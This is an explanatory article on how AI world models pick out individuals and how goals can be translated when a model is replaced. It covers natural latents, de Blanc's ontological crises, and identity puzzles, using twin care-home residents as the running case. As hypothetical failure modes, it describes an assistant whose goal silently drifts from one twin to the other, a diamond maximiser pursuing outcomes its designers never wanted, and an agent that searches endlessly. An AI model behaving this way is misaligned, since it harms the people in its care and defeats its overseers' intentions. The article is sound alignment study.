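The rule relies on one part of the world carrying information about another, which requires some uncertainty. If everything were certain in advance, there would be nothing to learn, and every boundary would do equally well. Any real observer is uncertain about molecules, so the rule can still work in practice. Wentworth isn't fully satisfied with this answer, because an observer who knew the state of every molecule should still be able to use the concept of a flower. The suggested repair is to require that the summary also predict the distant effects of an intervention, such as cutting the stem, since causes still have effects in a world without chance.

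Fine detail might also leak out in some form that air doesn't block, such as microwaves. Wentworth replies that the boundary doesn't have to be a physical surface, so the microwaves can count as "nearby". They matter only if they carry the detail to another object in the model, which they rarely do unless someone has set up an instrument to detect them.

A contorted boundary might need an even smaller summary than the flower's own outline does. It could, for example, also enclose every particle that ever touches the flower. Wentworth would prevent this by adding the boundary's complexity to its score, but leaves open how much weight to give complexity. That weight could change which boundary scores best.

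Commenters on the post pointed out that a petal is an object too, so the code might follow a petal. Wentworth accepts that a boundary around a petal would also be a local minimum, but it would not match the boundary the user drew. People can also refer to the north half of a flower or a particular cubic metre of air, but neither has a boundary that is a local minimum. There is no single right answer to where that cubic metre has gone five minutes later.

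One commenter pointed out that the flower minus a single cell would also be a local minimum. Wentworth replied that this is an odd object but a real one, since a person could keep track of it once someone had shown it to them. This is in tension with another of Wentworth's claims, that a user can draw the first boundary roughly and let the code find the nearest minimum. If minima can differ by one cell, the nearest one may not be the flower. The penalty for complexity would probably favour the whole flower, but nobody has shown this.

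Another commenter suspected that brains instead recognise recurring patterns and combine them, so that someone who knows "rubber" and "wine glass" would recognise a rubber wine glass at once. Wentworth replied that the two accounts are compatible. People never see most of a flower's structure, so they must infer from patterns in what they do see that something in it persists, and the boundary rule directly describes what persists. The commenter agreed that lasting structure often causes recurring patterns, but noted that words such as "running" and "cold" refer to patterns without any such structure. This limits the rule as a theory of concepts in general, but hardly affects its use for identifying a particular flower or woman.

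Trackers still mix up similar dancers on DanceTrack. This suggests that a third commenter was wrong to think that image recognition had nearly solved the problem and that commercial movement trackers use history well enough to tell twins apart.

### Flames, steel balls and a simulated cell

Wentworth had not tested the proposal on a simulated flower, which would take an enormous amount of computing. The post suggests trying it on a wave instead. Like a flower, a wave moves, changes shape and is made up of different particles over time, but simulating it takes much less computing.

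*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) comes closest to such a test, but uses a different method. It looks for *Markov blankets*, which are sets of boundary variables that make the inside of a thing independent of the outside once the boundary's history is known. The program labels each small element of a simulation as inside, boundary or environment, and an element's label can change over time. The user doesn't draw an initial boundary; the program looks for labels that allow a simple description of how the whole system behaves.

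One test used 200 simulated flames travelling along a fuse. A flame is a good stand-in for Wentworth's wave because it burns different material at each moment. In the best-scoring solution, the "inside" label followed the flame down the fuse and disappeared when the flame went out. Some runs converged on less sensible objects, such as the burnt stretch behind the flame, but these scored worse.

The other tests are less encouraging for following individuals. Newton's cradle is a row of hanging steel balls in which a ball that swings in at one end knocks out the ball at the other. The program most often labeled whichever balls were moving as the object, so the object jumped from one end of the row to the other, although no ball did. In a simulated cell, the program gave the outer membrane one label early on and another after it had grown rotating arms, and it split the nucleus into an early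 and a late object. Code for the flower problem must treat a bud and the open flower as one object. Beck and Ramstead define a type of object by how it affects its surroundings, so it isn't surprising that their program follows roles and stages. The experiments show that a program can find a moving object whose matter changes, but they don't test Wentworth's rule.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell have since developed a related idea that doesn't require a boundary. It concerns what two observations have in common. In *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), a latent variable $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* of two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ if it meets two conditions:

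- *Mediation.* Once $\Lambda$ is known, neither observation says anything more about the other, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- *Redundancy.* Either observation is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close to meeting both conditions. Once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one region give almost no further information about those in a distant one, and a careful measurement of any small region reveals the temperature. A complete list of the molecules' motions would meet the first condition but not the second, because nobody could work out the whole list from one region. A variable that always has the same value would trivially meet the second condition, but not the first.

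Real observations seldom meet either condition exactly. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) gives the example of two people watching one room through cameras in opposite corners. The intended natural latent is "what's in the room", but one per cent of noise is enough to rule out an exact one. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) adds that two quantities with a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution have an exact natural latent only in degenerate cases.

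The theory therefore measures errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The redundancy error of an observation $X_i$ is $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$, the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains when $X_i$ is known. The mediation error is $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$, the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share when $\Lambda$ is known.

### When translation is guaranteed

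Wentworth and Lorell use natural latents to ask when a variable in one agent's model must also be present, in some form, in another's. Suppose a nurse's model contains a variable $N$ and the assistant's contains a variable $A$. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The nurse and the assistant divide the evidence into the same two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$.
2. They give the same probability to every combination of values of $X_1$ and $X_2$.
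3. $N$ satisfies mediation in the nurse's model, and $A$ satisfies it in the assistant's.

Under these assumptions, $N$ is certain to be a function of $A$, whichever permitted variable the assistant uses, if and only if $N$ is a natural latent. Being a function of $A$ means that anyone who knew the value of $A$ could work out $N$.

The "if" half follows because $A$ accounts for everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share. The nurse can work out $N$ from either part, so $N$ is among the things they share, and $A$ must contain it. The "only if" half follows because the assistant could use the first observation itself as its variable, setting $A = X_1$. This satisfies mediation, since $X_2$ adds no information about $X_1$ once $X_1$ is known. So if $N$ is guaranteed to be a function of every permitted $A$, it must be a function of $X_1$ and, by the same argument, of $X_2$, which is the redundancy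 condition.

When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty that can remain about $N$ is limited by the sum of the errors:

$$H(N \mid A) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid A) + H(N \mid X_1) + H(N \mid X_2).$$

*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024), also by Wentworth and Lorell, includes a small check of this on real data. They ran a standard clustering program twice, from different starting points, on measurements of about 150 iris flowers. A similar calculation gave limits of 0.37 and 0.44 bits on how far the two sets of labels could disagree, and the actual disagreement was 0.22 bits, out of about 1.57. The limits were not strict here, because the two runs also made slightly different predictions. The clusters are also kinds of iris, not individual flowers.

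If $N$ isn't a natural latent, the assistant may still have a variable from which the nurse can recover $N$, perhaps because the same person designed both models or because both learned from the same records. But the nurse can't conclude from the assistant's accurate predictions that such a variable exists. A designer can still try to map one whole model onto another.

The second assumption is fragile. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) describes a cable that carries a million-bit message. One agent is almost certain that the message arrives intact, and another is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in $2^{50}$. Their probability distributions differ by only about 50 bits on a standard measure, which is tiny for a message of that size. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the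 whole message and the second's is empty, and both meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

The example is extreme, and one reader objected that the two agents believe very different things about the cable. Wentworth and Lorell found a way to construct natural latents that avoids the worst of the problem, though their limit on the error grows with the number of observations. Even so, two models that usually make similar predictions may not be similar enough for the theorem to apply.

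Some variables are partly random, so no observation can determine them, but they meet a weaker form of redundancy in which one observation reveals as much about the variable as both do together. The online version of *Natural Latents* originally announced a proof that any such variable implies the existence of another that observations do determine, with only moderately larger errors. That proof was wrong, which left a gap in the theory until August 2026, when Lorell published a correct one in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. AI models helped to find the new proof, and the proof checker Lean verified it. It limits the growth in total error to a factor of at most 1,771. Others soon reduced this bound to 96, which is still too large to be informative unless the original errors are very small.

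### The shape of a teacup

*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* applies natural latents to a single object, a simulated teacup made of many particles. If the cup doesn't bend, the simulation doesn't need to store every particle's path separately. It can store the path and orientation of one reference particle, which Wentworth and Lorell call the cup's trajectory, and the positions of the other particles relative to it, which they call the cup's geometry.

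The cup's shape is shared across moments. Anyone who saw all the particles at one time could work it out, so redundancy holds. If the cup also moves about randomly for long enough, its earlier position doesn't help predict its later one. The shape is then the only information an early moment carries about a much later one, so mediation holds. The trajectory is shared across particles instead, since anyone who knows the shape can work out the whole cup's path from the path of any one particle. By the translation theorem, if two agents make the same predictions about the particles and each has a variable like this for the shape, their variables must carry the same information.

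Wentworth and Lorell say that this is a sketch and that they prove nothing about it. They also point out a flaw that matters a great deal for tracking individuals. If the scene contains several rigid objects, the variable that all the moments share is a single description of every object's shape, and the definition doesn't divide it into one variable per cup. They say the model needs changing to handle this, but don't say how.

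Even with that change, shape would not distinguish two cups from the same factory. Only their trajectories would differ, so the model would have to follow each cup continuously, as a tracker does. A later post by Wentworth and Lorell, *Interoperable High Level Structures* (2024), doesn't solve this problem, because its main proposal for nouns assumes that minds can already pick out objects.

That post also gives a tree's genome as an example of a natural latent, since someone could read it from any of many small parts of the tree. The choice of parts matters. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* observed that you can't tell from any single atom in a dog that it belongs to a dog. A property can also be natural across all the parts of one individual and belong to another individual too. In the care home, Ana and her twin share a genome, so a drop of Ana's blood would reveal that genome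 but not which twin it came from.

### Ana or Bea?

Suppose one of the twins sits in the armchair from noon until one o'clock, and is equally likely to be Ana or Bea. The nurse's variable $N$ is which twin it is, so there is one bit of uncertainty to begin with. A camera takes a picture at noon and another at one. Each identifies the woman correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. Mediation then holds exactly, because the pictures have nothing in common except who is in them. The redundancy error of each picture is

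$$H(N \mid X_i) = -0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}.$$

If the assistant has another variable that explains what the two pictures share, the theorem guarantees that at most $0.29 + 0.29$, or about 0.57 bits, of uncertainty about $N$ will remain. This is a weak guarantee, because there was only one bit of uncertainty to begin with. The table compares this bound with the bounds for other kinds of evidence, assuming the same kind is available at noon and at one.

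| Evidence at each time | Uncertainty left by one observation | Most that can remain after translation |
|---|---|---|
| A wristband scan that is right 99.9% of the time | 0.01 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Three pictures, each right 95% of the time | 0.04 bits | 0.09 bits |
| One picture that is right 95% of the time | 0.29 bits | 0.57 bits |
| A view that can't tell Ana from Bea | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The second row groups observations into larger batches, as *Natural Latents* recommends. The improvement is large, but it depends on the pictures' errors being independent. Three pictures showing the same borrowed cardigan would be little better than one. The cardigan would also weaken mediation, because two pictures would match for a reason unrelated to who is wearing it.

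In the last row, redundancy fails completely, and batches don't help because a thousand such views would still leave a full bit of uncertainty about which twin is in the chair. Under the theorem, the assistant could use a variable that carries no information about which twin it is and still predict both views as well as the nurse does. The world model that represents residents only by their faces has this defect. Under Wentworth's boundary rule, one particular woman would still be Ana, because her bones and memories persist whether or not a camera can see them. But the translation theorem covers only what the chosen observations reveal. In a discussion of *Natural Latents*, a commenter noted that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine, which is part of what researchers call the pointers problem.

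The calculation also assumes that the same woman is in the chair at noon and at one. If the twins might have swapped places in between, the two pictures no longer share a single value for "which twin it is". The assistant has to determine which observations belong to one individual before it can look for what they have in common.

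## Translating a goal when the world model is replaced

Suppose the care home gives the assistant a new world model that predicts better than the old one. The old model had an entry for each resident, and the goal of giving Ana her medicine refers to one of those entries. The new model describes moving bodies and has no entry for Ana. The utility function takes states of the old model as input, so it can't assign a value to any state in the new one.

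*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced the term *ontological crisis* for this situation. In one example, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of moving atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, which may not contain atoms. De Blanc rejects defining the goal on sensory input, which would avoid the crisis, because designers care about what happens in the world. Designers may not understand a model the agent has learned for itself well enough to assign new utilities by hand, so they need an automatic way to translate the old goal.

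### Making each model simulate the other

De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a transition matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of each next state, with one column for each current state. A sensor matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Both models have the same possible actions and observations.

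The method looks for a probabilistic map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. For each new state $s$, the map gives the probability $\phi(t \mid s)$ that it corresponds to the old state $t$. The translated utility is the average

$$U_1(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\,U_0(t).$$

To choose $\phi$, the method also looks for a reverse map $\psi$ from old states to new ones. (De Blanc writes it as $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not be a true inverse.) With both maps, the old model can stand in for the new one:

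1. Translate a new state into old states with $\phi$.
2. Use the old model to predict what an action will do.
3. Translate the prediction back with $\psi$.

The result should be close to the new model's own prediction. The new model should be able to stand in for the old one in the same way, and a state and its translation should lead to similar observations. The method therefore chooses the $\phi$ and $\psi$ that minimise

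$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi).$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, summed over the columns. It is zero when $q$ matches $p$ and grows when $q$ gives low probability to things that are likely under $p$. The sensor terms follow de Blanc's verbal definition because the printed formula has an extra map in each, and the matrix dimensions don't match.

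### The corridor with five places

In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

A program searched for the two maps by starting from random values and making small improvements. It found several different solutions, and the table shows the best from ten runs. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, in which the old places have utilities of 1 to 4 from left to right.

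| New place | Matching old place | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if further right is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. The map also gives a sensible result for the second goal. If it had to match each new place to exactly one old place, two neighbouring places would have the same utility, and the agent would have no reason to move from one to the other.

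The simulation is less accurate than the translated goal. Moving right from place 3 always leads to place 4, but the old model, used through these maps, gives place 4 a probability of only 36% and the right end 50%. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the old places, which the round trip recovers at least 85% of the time, but it recovers the middle of the longer corridor only 28% of the time.

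De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. If each of 20 residents can be in any of 30 rooms, there are about $3.5 \times 10^{29}$ arrangements, and $\phi$ needs a number for every pair of old and new states. In an early online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader called the search for specific algorithms premature while so many philosophical questions remained open. Another asked why the method uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. The choice of measure, however, doesn't affect whether the method keeps the twins apart.

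### Why structure cannot tell Ana from Bea

De Blanc requires $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. This is reasonable because labels are arbitrary in models learned from observation. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) shows that, for models like de Blanc's but without actions, the probabilities of three consecutive observations determine the whole model under general conditions, except for the labels of the hidden states.

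But if labels don't count, the method can't use the fact that an old entry has the name "Ana". Let $P$ be the matrix that makes Ana and Bea trade places completely in every old state. Suppose that the old model treats the twins alike, so that

$$P\,T_0^x = T_0^x\,P \ \text{ for every action } x, \qquad A_0 P = A_0.$$

The first condition means that swapping the twins and then acting gives the same result as acting and then swapping them, as with the action "give the pills to the woman in the armchair". The second condition means that the swap doesn't change what the assistant observes.

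Now replace $\phi$ with $P\phi$ and $\psi$ with $\psi P$. Exchanging the twins twice changes nothing, so $PP$ is the identity, and

$$(\psi P)\,T_0^x\,(P\phi) = \psi\,T_0^x\,PP\phi = \psi\,T_0^x\,\phi, \qquad A_0(P\phi) = A_0\phi.$$

The first two terms of the score therefore stay the same. In the third term, the new model's simulation of the old one becomes $P(\phi T_1^x \psi)P$. Since $T_0^x$ equals $P T_0^x P$, $P$ rearranges the rows and columns of both matrices in the same way, and the divergence between them is unchanged. The fourth term stays the same because $A_0$ equals $A_0P$, so $P$ again rearranges the columns of both matrices in the same way.

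The two maps score exactly the same, but if one translates the goal into looking after Ana, the other translates it into looking after Bea. Any other measure that ignores labels would also give a tie. The tie is harmless for a general goal such as keeping all the residents healthy. The corridor has no such tie, because the agent can tell one end from the other.

The proof uses only the symmetry of the old model, so better sensors in the new one don't help. A new camera may show that one of the women has a mole on her chin, but the old model contains no information about which twin has it.

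The search will tend to settle on one twin, depending on where it happened to start, and the assistant will then act as if there were no doubt. This is because a map that treats each body in the new model as equally likely to be Ana or Bea gets a worse score than either definite map. After body 1 takes a pill, for example, the new model can predict which body has taken it, but the old model, used through the undecided map, can't.

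A designer could prevent this by finding all the tied maps and averaging the utilities they give. The assistant would then treat each woman as 50% likely to be Ana. With the earlier values for giving medicine, giving it immediately would be worth −20 and asking a nurse would be worth 4, so the assistant would ask. Without this safeguard, the error would be hard to notice. Staff would probably spot a goal that had become nonsense, but an assistant whose goal had moved from Ana to Bea would still be taking competent care of a resident.

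### What breaks the tie

A mark can distinguish the twins if the old model recorded it. If a wristband scan usually reads "Ana" for one twin and "Bea" for the other, exchanging the twins changes the sensor matrix, so $A_0P$ no longer equals $A_0$. A habit can also distinguish them. If Ana nearly always goes back to room 4 and Bea doesn't, $P$ no longer commutes with the transition matrices.

Past observations can help match people between models even if the twins look and behave alike. Suppose that just before the change, the old model gave a 90% probability that Ana was in the armchair, and the new model has body 1 there. This favours the map that matches body 1 to Ana by 9 to 1. A designer could add this evidence to De Blanc's score, which compares only how the models work and not their current estimates of the world's state. But if the old model's labels were right only 55% of the time,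 as in the earlier example of a tracker after ten meetings, the odds would be only 11 to 9.

A causal record such as Monday's enrolment can connect the goal to Ana without using the old entry. The assistant still has the photograph after the change, and the new model can represent a woman standing in front of the camera on Monday. The photograph alone would fit either twin, so the new model also needs evidence, such as a series of wristband scans, that links that woman to one of the bodies it is tracking now.

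Someone can also supply examples of the same events described in both models. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses such paired descriptions to define a translation between an AI's ontology and a person's. Each ontology describes a course of events with a list of numbers, and a *linear ontology translation* is a linear function that turns the AI's list into the person's for every course of events. If a nurse describes an event as "Ana took her pill" and the new model describes it as "body 1 took a pill", a translation that matches body 1 to Bea is wrong because it produces "Bea took her pill".

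### How common are ties?

Exact ties are rare, according to a theorem by Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*. They study when two models' representations of the same kind of data, such as images, can be matched without any known pairs, using only how far apart the data points are and how often each kind occurs. Under their assumptions, there is exactly one correct match if and only if the data have no symmetry.

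Syrota and colleagues give the example of data on the surface of a sphere. If the data are evenly spread, every rotation gives an equally good match. A single cluster rules out most rotations but not those about the axis through its centre, while three suitable clusters leave only one match. They also prove that an arbitrarily small change to the data can remove every symmetry, and that a small enough change can't create a symmetry in data that had none.

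This is encouraging because real twins always differ in some way. But the difference has to show in the data, and the theorem assumes that each model represents different data points differently. A model that describes residents only by their faces may fail to do this.

Matching can also fail when several matches fit almost equally well. In *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, Xu and Kanan (2026) studied programs that match colours using only the differences between them. If the hues are evenly spaced around a circle, shifting every colour by one step leaves those differences unchanged, so a program cannot distinguish the shifted match from the correct one. On an artificial set of this kind, 64 times as much searching barely reduced the error.

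Xu and Kanan then took 93 representations from image models and tried to match the colours in one half of each representation to those in the other half. With nine evenly spaced hues, 75% of the matches were badly wrong, although none of the representations was exactly symmetric. This fell to 2% with nine colours chosen to avoid symmetry, and to 15% with nine random colours. A designer who expects to replace the model should therefore record, while the old model is still running, something that clearly distinguishes Ana from Bea, because a slight difference is not enough.

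### The diamond maximiser

The best-known example of an ontological crisis in AI safety is an imaginary agent that tries to make as much diamond as possible. The goal seems easy to define, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent has unlimited computing power, so finding good plans is not a problem.

Suppose the agent's designers know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum mechanics. They allow the agent to consider only universes made of indivisible, classical atoms, and they tell it how light in such a universe would produce its camera images. The real universe isn't like that, so simple atomic theories will fail to predict what the camera shows. But a universe of classical atoms could contain an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls the camera. Such a universe may be the simplest explanation of the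 images that the agent can consider.

The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the computer. It would give no value to the diamonds that people can see and touch, because under its theory they are only part of a simulation. Nobody intended this result, and the agent's behavior would be hard to predict.

A sensible agent would instead conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and keep making diamonds. Finding a general rule for translating goals in this way is the *utility rebinding* problem. It could arise long before an AI system discovers new physics, because the system may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

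Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that, by default, if something an agent values turns out to consist of certain parts, the agent should value those parts as it valued the whole. Someone who cares about heat should still care about it after learning that it is the disordered motion of particles. Arbital presents this as a recommendation, because an agent that stopped caring about heat would be just as consistent. The default can leave questions open. Someone who valued the "heat" of both fires and chilli peppers would have to decide whether to value both after learning from physics that they are different things. The diamond maximiser would have to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon.

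A solution for diamonds might not work for Ana. Any diamond serves the agent's goal as well as any other, so a translation that confuses two diamonds does no harm. Under the default, the assistant would value the cells that make up Ana, but it would still have to determine which cells those are. A boundary like the one Wentworth proposes for a flower, or a natural latent, might help identify them.

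Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that several different problems go by one name. A new model may be more or less detailed, as when physicists discovered the parts of atoms. The context may change what a concept means, as with a gesture that is neutral in one culture and insulting in another. A goal may turn out to refer to something that doesn't exist. The problem with the twins can occur without any of these, since the new model may be just as detailed as the old one and still have two entries that fit Ana equally well.

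### Do people and fixed models avoid the problem?

People seem to cope easily with changes of ontology because they keep their everyday model of the world. Physics students, for example, rarely change what they care about after a course on quantum mechanics. They still think in terms of people and furniture, and use quantum mechanics for particular calculations, so a student who cares about her sister never has to work out which part of a wave function corresponds to her.

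When people give up part of their everyday model, their goals sometimes change. Pärnpuu gives the example of a devout Christian who loses her faith. She may still want to help the poor, but she needs a new basis for doing so, and she may lose other goals. The example suggests that the assistant could keep its old entry for Ana and connect the new model to it. Both models would have to run side by side for a while so that the assistant can learn which body the old entry has been following.

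Another objection is that an agent whose probabilities and utilities are both defined in one ontology can never switch to another. If that ontology is flexible enough, the agent will describe every discovery in the original terms. Otherwise, it will become increasingly confused. Its utility function remains defined in both cases.

This is true, but the diamond maximiser is such an agent, and it still ends up pursuing something its designers never wanted, even though its goal remains well defined throughout. Fixing the ontology therefore preserves the formula for the goal but does not ensure that the formula keeps its connection to the world.

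## When one individual turns out to be two, or none

So far we have mostly assumed that there is exactly one Ana, and the difficulty has been finding her. But a world model can also have two entries for one woman, one entry for two women, or an entry for nobody. More evidence can correct these mistakes, but it can't help in the same way when the number of individuals actually changes, as when an iceberg breaks in half or an operator copies a running AI system. A system may then know every relevant fact and still have to decide which of the pieces or copies, if any, its goal is about.

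### Two entries for one person

The ancient Greeks called the bright evening star Hesperus and the bright morning star Phosphorus. Both are the planet Venus. An astronomer who wanted to observe each of them would still have both goals after learning this, because both were already about Venus.

Merging two entries can still change what a system does. Suppose the assistant has entries for "Ana Costa" and "A. Costa", who are the same person, and its utility function adds up the health of everyone on its list. An hour of its time would improve Ana's health by 3 points or Bea's by 5. With the duplicate entry, helping Ana scores 3 + 3 = 6, so the assistant helps her. After the merger, helping Ana scores only 3, so it helps Bea. This is what the designer wanted, because the utility function was meant to count each resident once.

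Instructions are harder to merge. If each entry has an order for one pill a day, the merged entry could call for one pill or two. Two orders for the same drug are probably one order recorded twice, while orders for an antibiotic and a painkiller are probably separate. Whoever wrote the orders wanted Ana to have what she needs, so the assistant should check with that person before adding the doses or dropping one.

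### One entry for two people

Now suppose the assistant mistook the twins for one resident. Its entry for "Ana" contains Monday's photograph of Ana and a month of sightings, most of them of Bea. A goal about "Ana" could refer to the woman in the photograph, the woman most of the entry describes, both, or nobody until someone corrects the records.

If the nurse who enrolled Ana ordered the medicine, the nurse surely meant it for the woman in the photograph. But some goals come from the entry itself. A doctor who reads that the resident has fallen twice and orders a walking frame wants whoever fell to get it, and that may be Bea. When the assistant splits the entry, it should therefore assign each goal to the twin described by the observation that prompted it. In the meantime, some precautions can cover both women. If the entry records a penicillin allergy, neither should get penicillin, but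 giving both of them Ana's pills would be dangerous.

### An entry for nobody

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet near the Sun was disturbing Mercury's orbit. Astronomers called it Vulcan and searched for it for decades. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the orbit without Vulcan. Anyone whose goal was to photograph Vulcan was bound to fail, but someone who wanted to find it only to explain Mercury's orbit could use relativity instead.

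A machine with the first kind of goal might never give up. Let $e$ be the probability that the individual exists, $s(a)$ the chance that action $a$ achieves the goal if so, and $u_0$ the utility if there is no such individual. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the expected utility of $a$ is

$$e\,s(a) + (1-e)\,u_0.$$

As long as the system's actions don't affect whether the individual exists, the second term is the same for every action, so the best action is the one with the highest $s(a)$, whether $e$ is 90% or one in a million. Unless the goal penalizes searching or the system has something else to do, it will keep searching. Whoever set the goal would almost certainly prefer to hear that there is probably nothing to find.

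Several systems can share a goal about an individual that doesn't exist. Lanier (2013), in *Intentional Identity*, discusses a case that the philosopher Peter Geach published in 1967. A newspaper invents a story about a witch. Hob reads it and thinks that she has blighted Bob's mare, and Nob reads it and wonders whether she killed Cob's sow. In some sense they are thinking about the same witch, although no witch exists. Some philosophers have responded by accepting non-existent witches as a kind of object. Lanier argues instead that "she" works like a description, and that a causal connection, such as the article they both read, links the two men's thoughts.

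Two assistants that read the same false note about a visit from Ana's sister could prepare for the visit together, with one saving the sister a chair and the other saving her a lunch. Their agreement would not be evidence that the sister exists. If the nurse only wanted Ana to have company on Friday, the assistants should look for another visitor.

### What counts as surviving a change

Change is puzzling even when nothing divides. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, if a thing really changes, it seems it can't be the same thing afterwards, but if it isn't the same thing, then nothing has changed. Aristotle answered that a thing survives accidental changes but not essential ones.

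Which changes are essential may depend on the kind of thing. Wiggins (1967) gave this view its best-known modern form in *Identity and Spatio-Temporal Continuity*, and distinguished kinds that a thing belongs to for as long as it exists, such as "animal", from phases it passes through, such as "caterpillar". Someone who asks an assistant to keep a caterpillar alive presumably means the animal, and would not want the assistant to stop it from becoming a butterfly.

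The right kind isn't always obvious. If a thief melts down a gold ring, the gold survives and the ring doesn't. An owner who points to the ring and says "Guard this" could mean the ring or the gold. Someone who inherited it from a grandmother probably means the ring, while a dealer in scrap gold would be content with the gold. People's judgments about persistence also seem to depend on what a thing is for. *Folk teleology drives persistence judgments* (Tobia, Rose and Schaffer, 2017) found in four studies that people's beliefs about a thing's purpose directly affected whether they thought it had persisted.

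### The closest continuer

Kinds alone don't settle Thomas Hobbes's version of the ship of Theseus puzzle. Over the years, workers replace every plank of a ship, and a collector builds a second ship from the old planks. Both are ships, and each has some claim to be the original.

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that the original is whichever later thing continues it most closely, provided that it does so closely enough. If $c(y)$ measures how closely a later thing $y$ continues the original, and $\tau$ is the least closeness that counts, then $y$ is the original if and only if

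$$c(y) \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad c(y) > c(z) \text{ for every rival } z.$$

Say $\tau$ is 0.5, the repaired ship scores 0.7 and the collector's ship scores 0.6. The repaired ship then counts as the original. But if it had burned down before the collector finished, the collector's ship would have counted as the original, although nothing about that ship would be different. Critics find this odd, and it could give a machine a bad incentive. If an assistant that has to keep Theseus's ship safe reapplies the rule each day to whatever is left, it might let the repaired ship burn and guard the other.

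The rule works better as a description of how people judge. The psychologists Lance Rips, Sergey Blok and George Newman built a theory on it, which Rips describes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Straat Science*. In their theory, the later thing must be a causal outgrowth of the earlier one. The strips from a shredded magazine grew out of it, but probably not closely enough to be that magazine.

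In one of their experiments, participants read about an iceberg that split into two pieces of varying size, and said which piece, if either, was the original. A mathematical version of the theory fitted the participants' answers. In another experiment, participants saw Y-shaped maps of streets or rivers and said which branch, if either, continued the trunk. As the theory predicts, their answers depended both on how well the better branch continued the trunk and on how much better it did so than the other branch.

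People don't always answer as the theory predicts when "both" is an option. *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* (De Freitas and Rips, 2024) reports that as many as half the participants in a later iceberg experiment said that both pieces were the original. Rips, Blok and Newman had found something similar with an animal that split into two copies. Taken literally, "both" is impossible, because if each piece were numerically identical to the original, the pieces would be identical to each other, yet they are in different places.

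### When a person divides

Philosophers also disagree about what has to continue for a person to persist. Sauchelli contrasts two main views in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*. Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism, which persists as long as its internal organisation does. On the psychological approach, each of us is a mind, held together by things such as memory, character and intentions. If machines keep a patient's body alive after all memory and consciousness have gone, the patient still exists on the first view but not on the second.

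People also disagree about brain transplants, though most think a person goes with their mind. In an experiment in *The moral self and moral duties*, participants had to say which of two patients was their real partner after a transplant. When the partner's psychology was unchanged, 76% chose the patient with the partner's brain and a stranger's body, and 6% chose the patient with the partner's body and a stranger's brain. If the partner had lost all memories, 63% still chose the patient with the partner's brain. If the partner had lost all moral conscience, 51% did, and 40% said that neither patient was their partner.

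The philosopher Derek Parfit made the problem harder by imagining that surgeons divide a person's brain and put each half into a new body. Suppose this happens to Ana, and two women, whom we can call Left and Right, wake up with her memories and character. If only one half had survived the operation, the psychological approach would say that Ana had survived with it. With two, there are three possible answers, and each has a problem:

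- Ana is one of them. But the two are equally good candidates, so nothing could make it Left and not Right.
- Ana is both. But Left and Right are two people, who can go to different rooms and think different thoughts.
- Ana is neither. But then a second success has turned survival into death.

Parfit accepted that Ana is neither woman, but denied that this is as bad as death. He held that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and Ana has that with both women. Nozick's rule also implies that Ana is neither, because the two women continue her equally closely.

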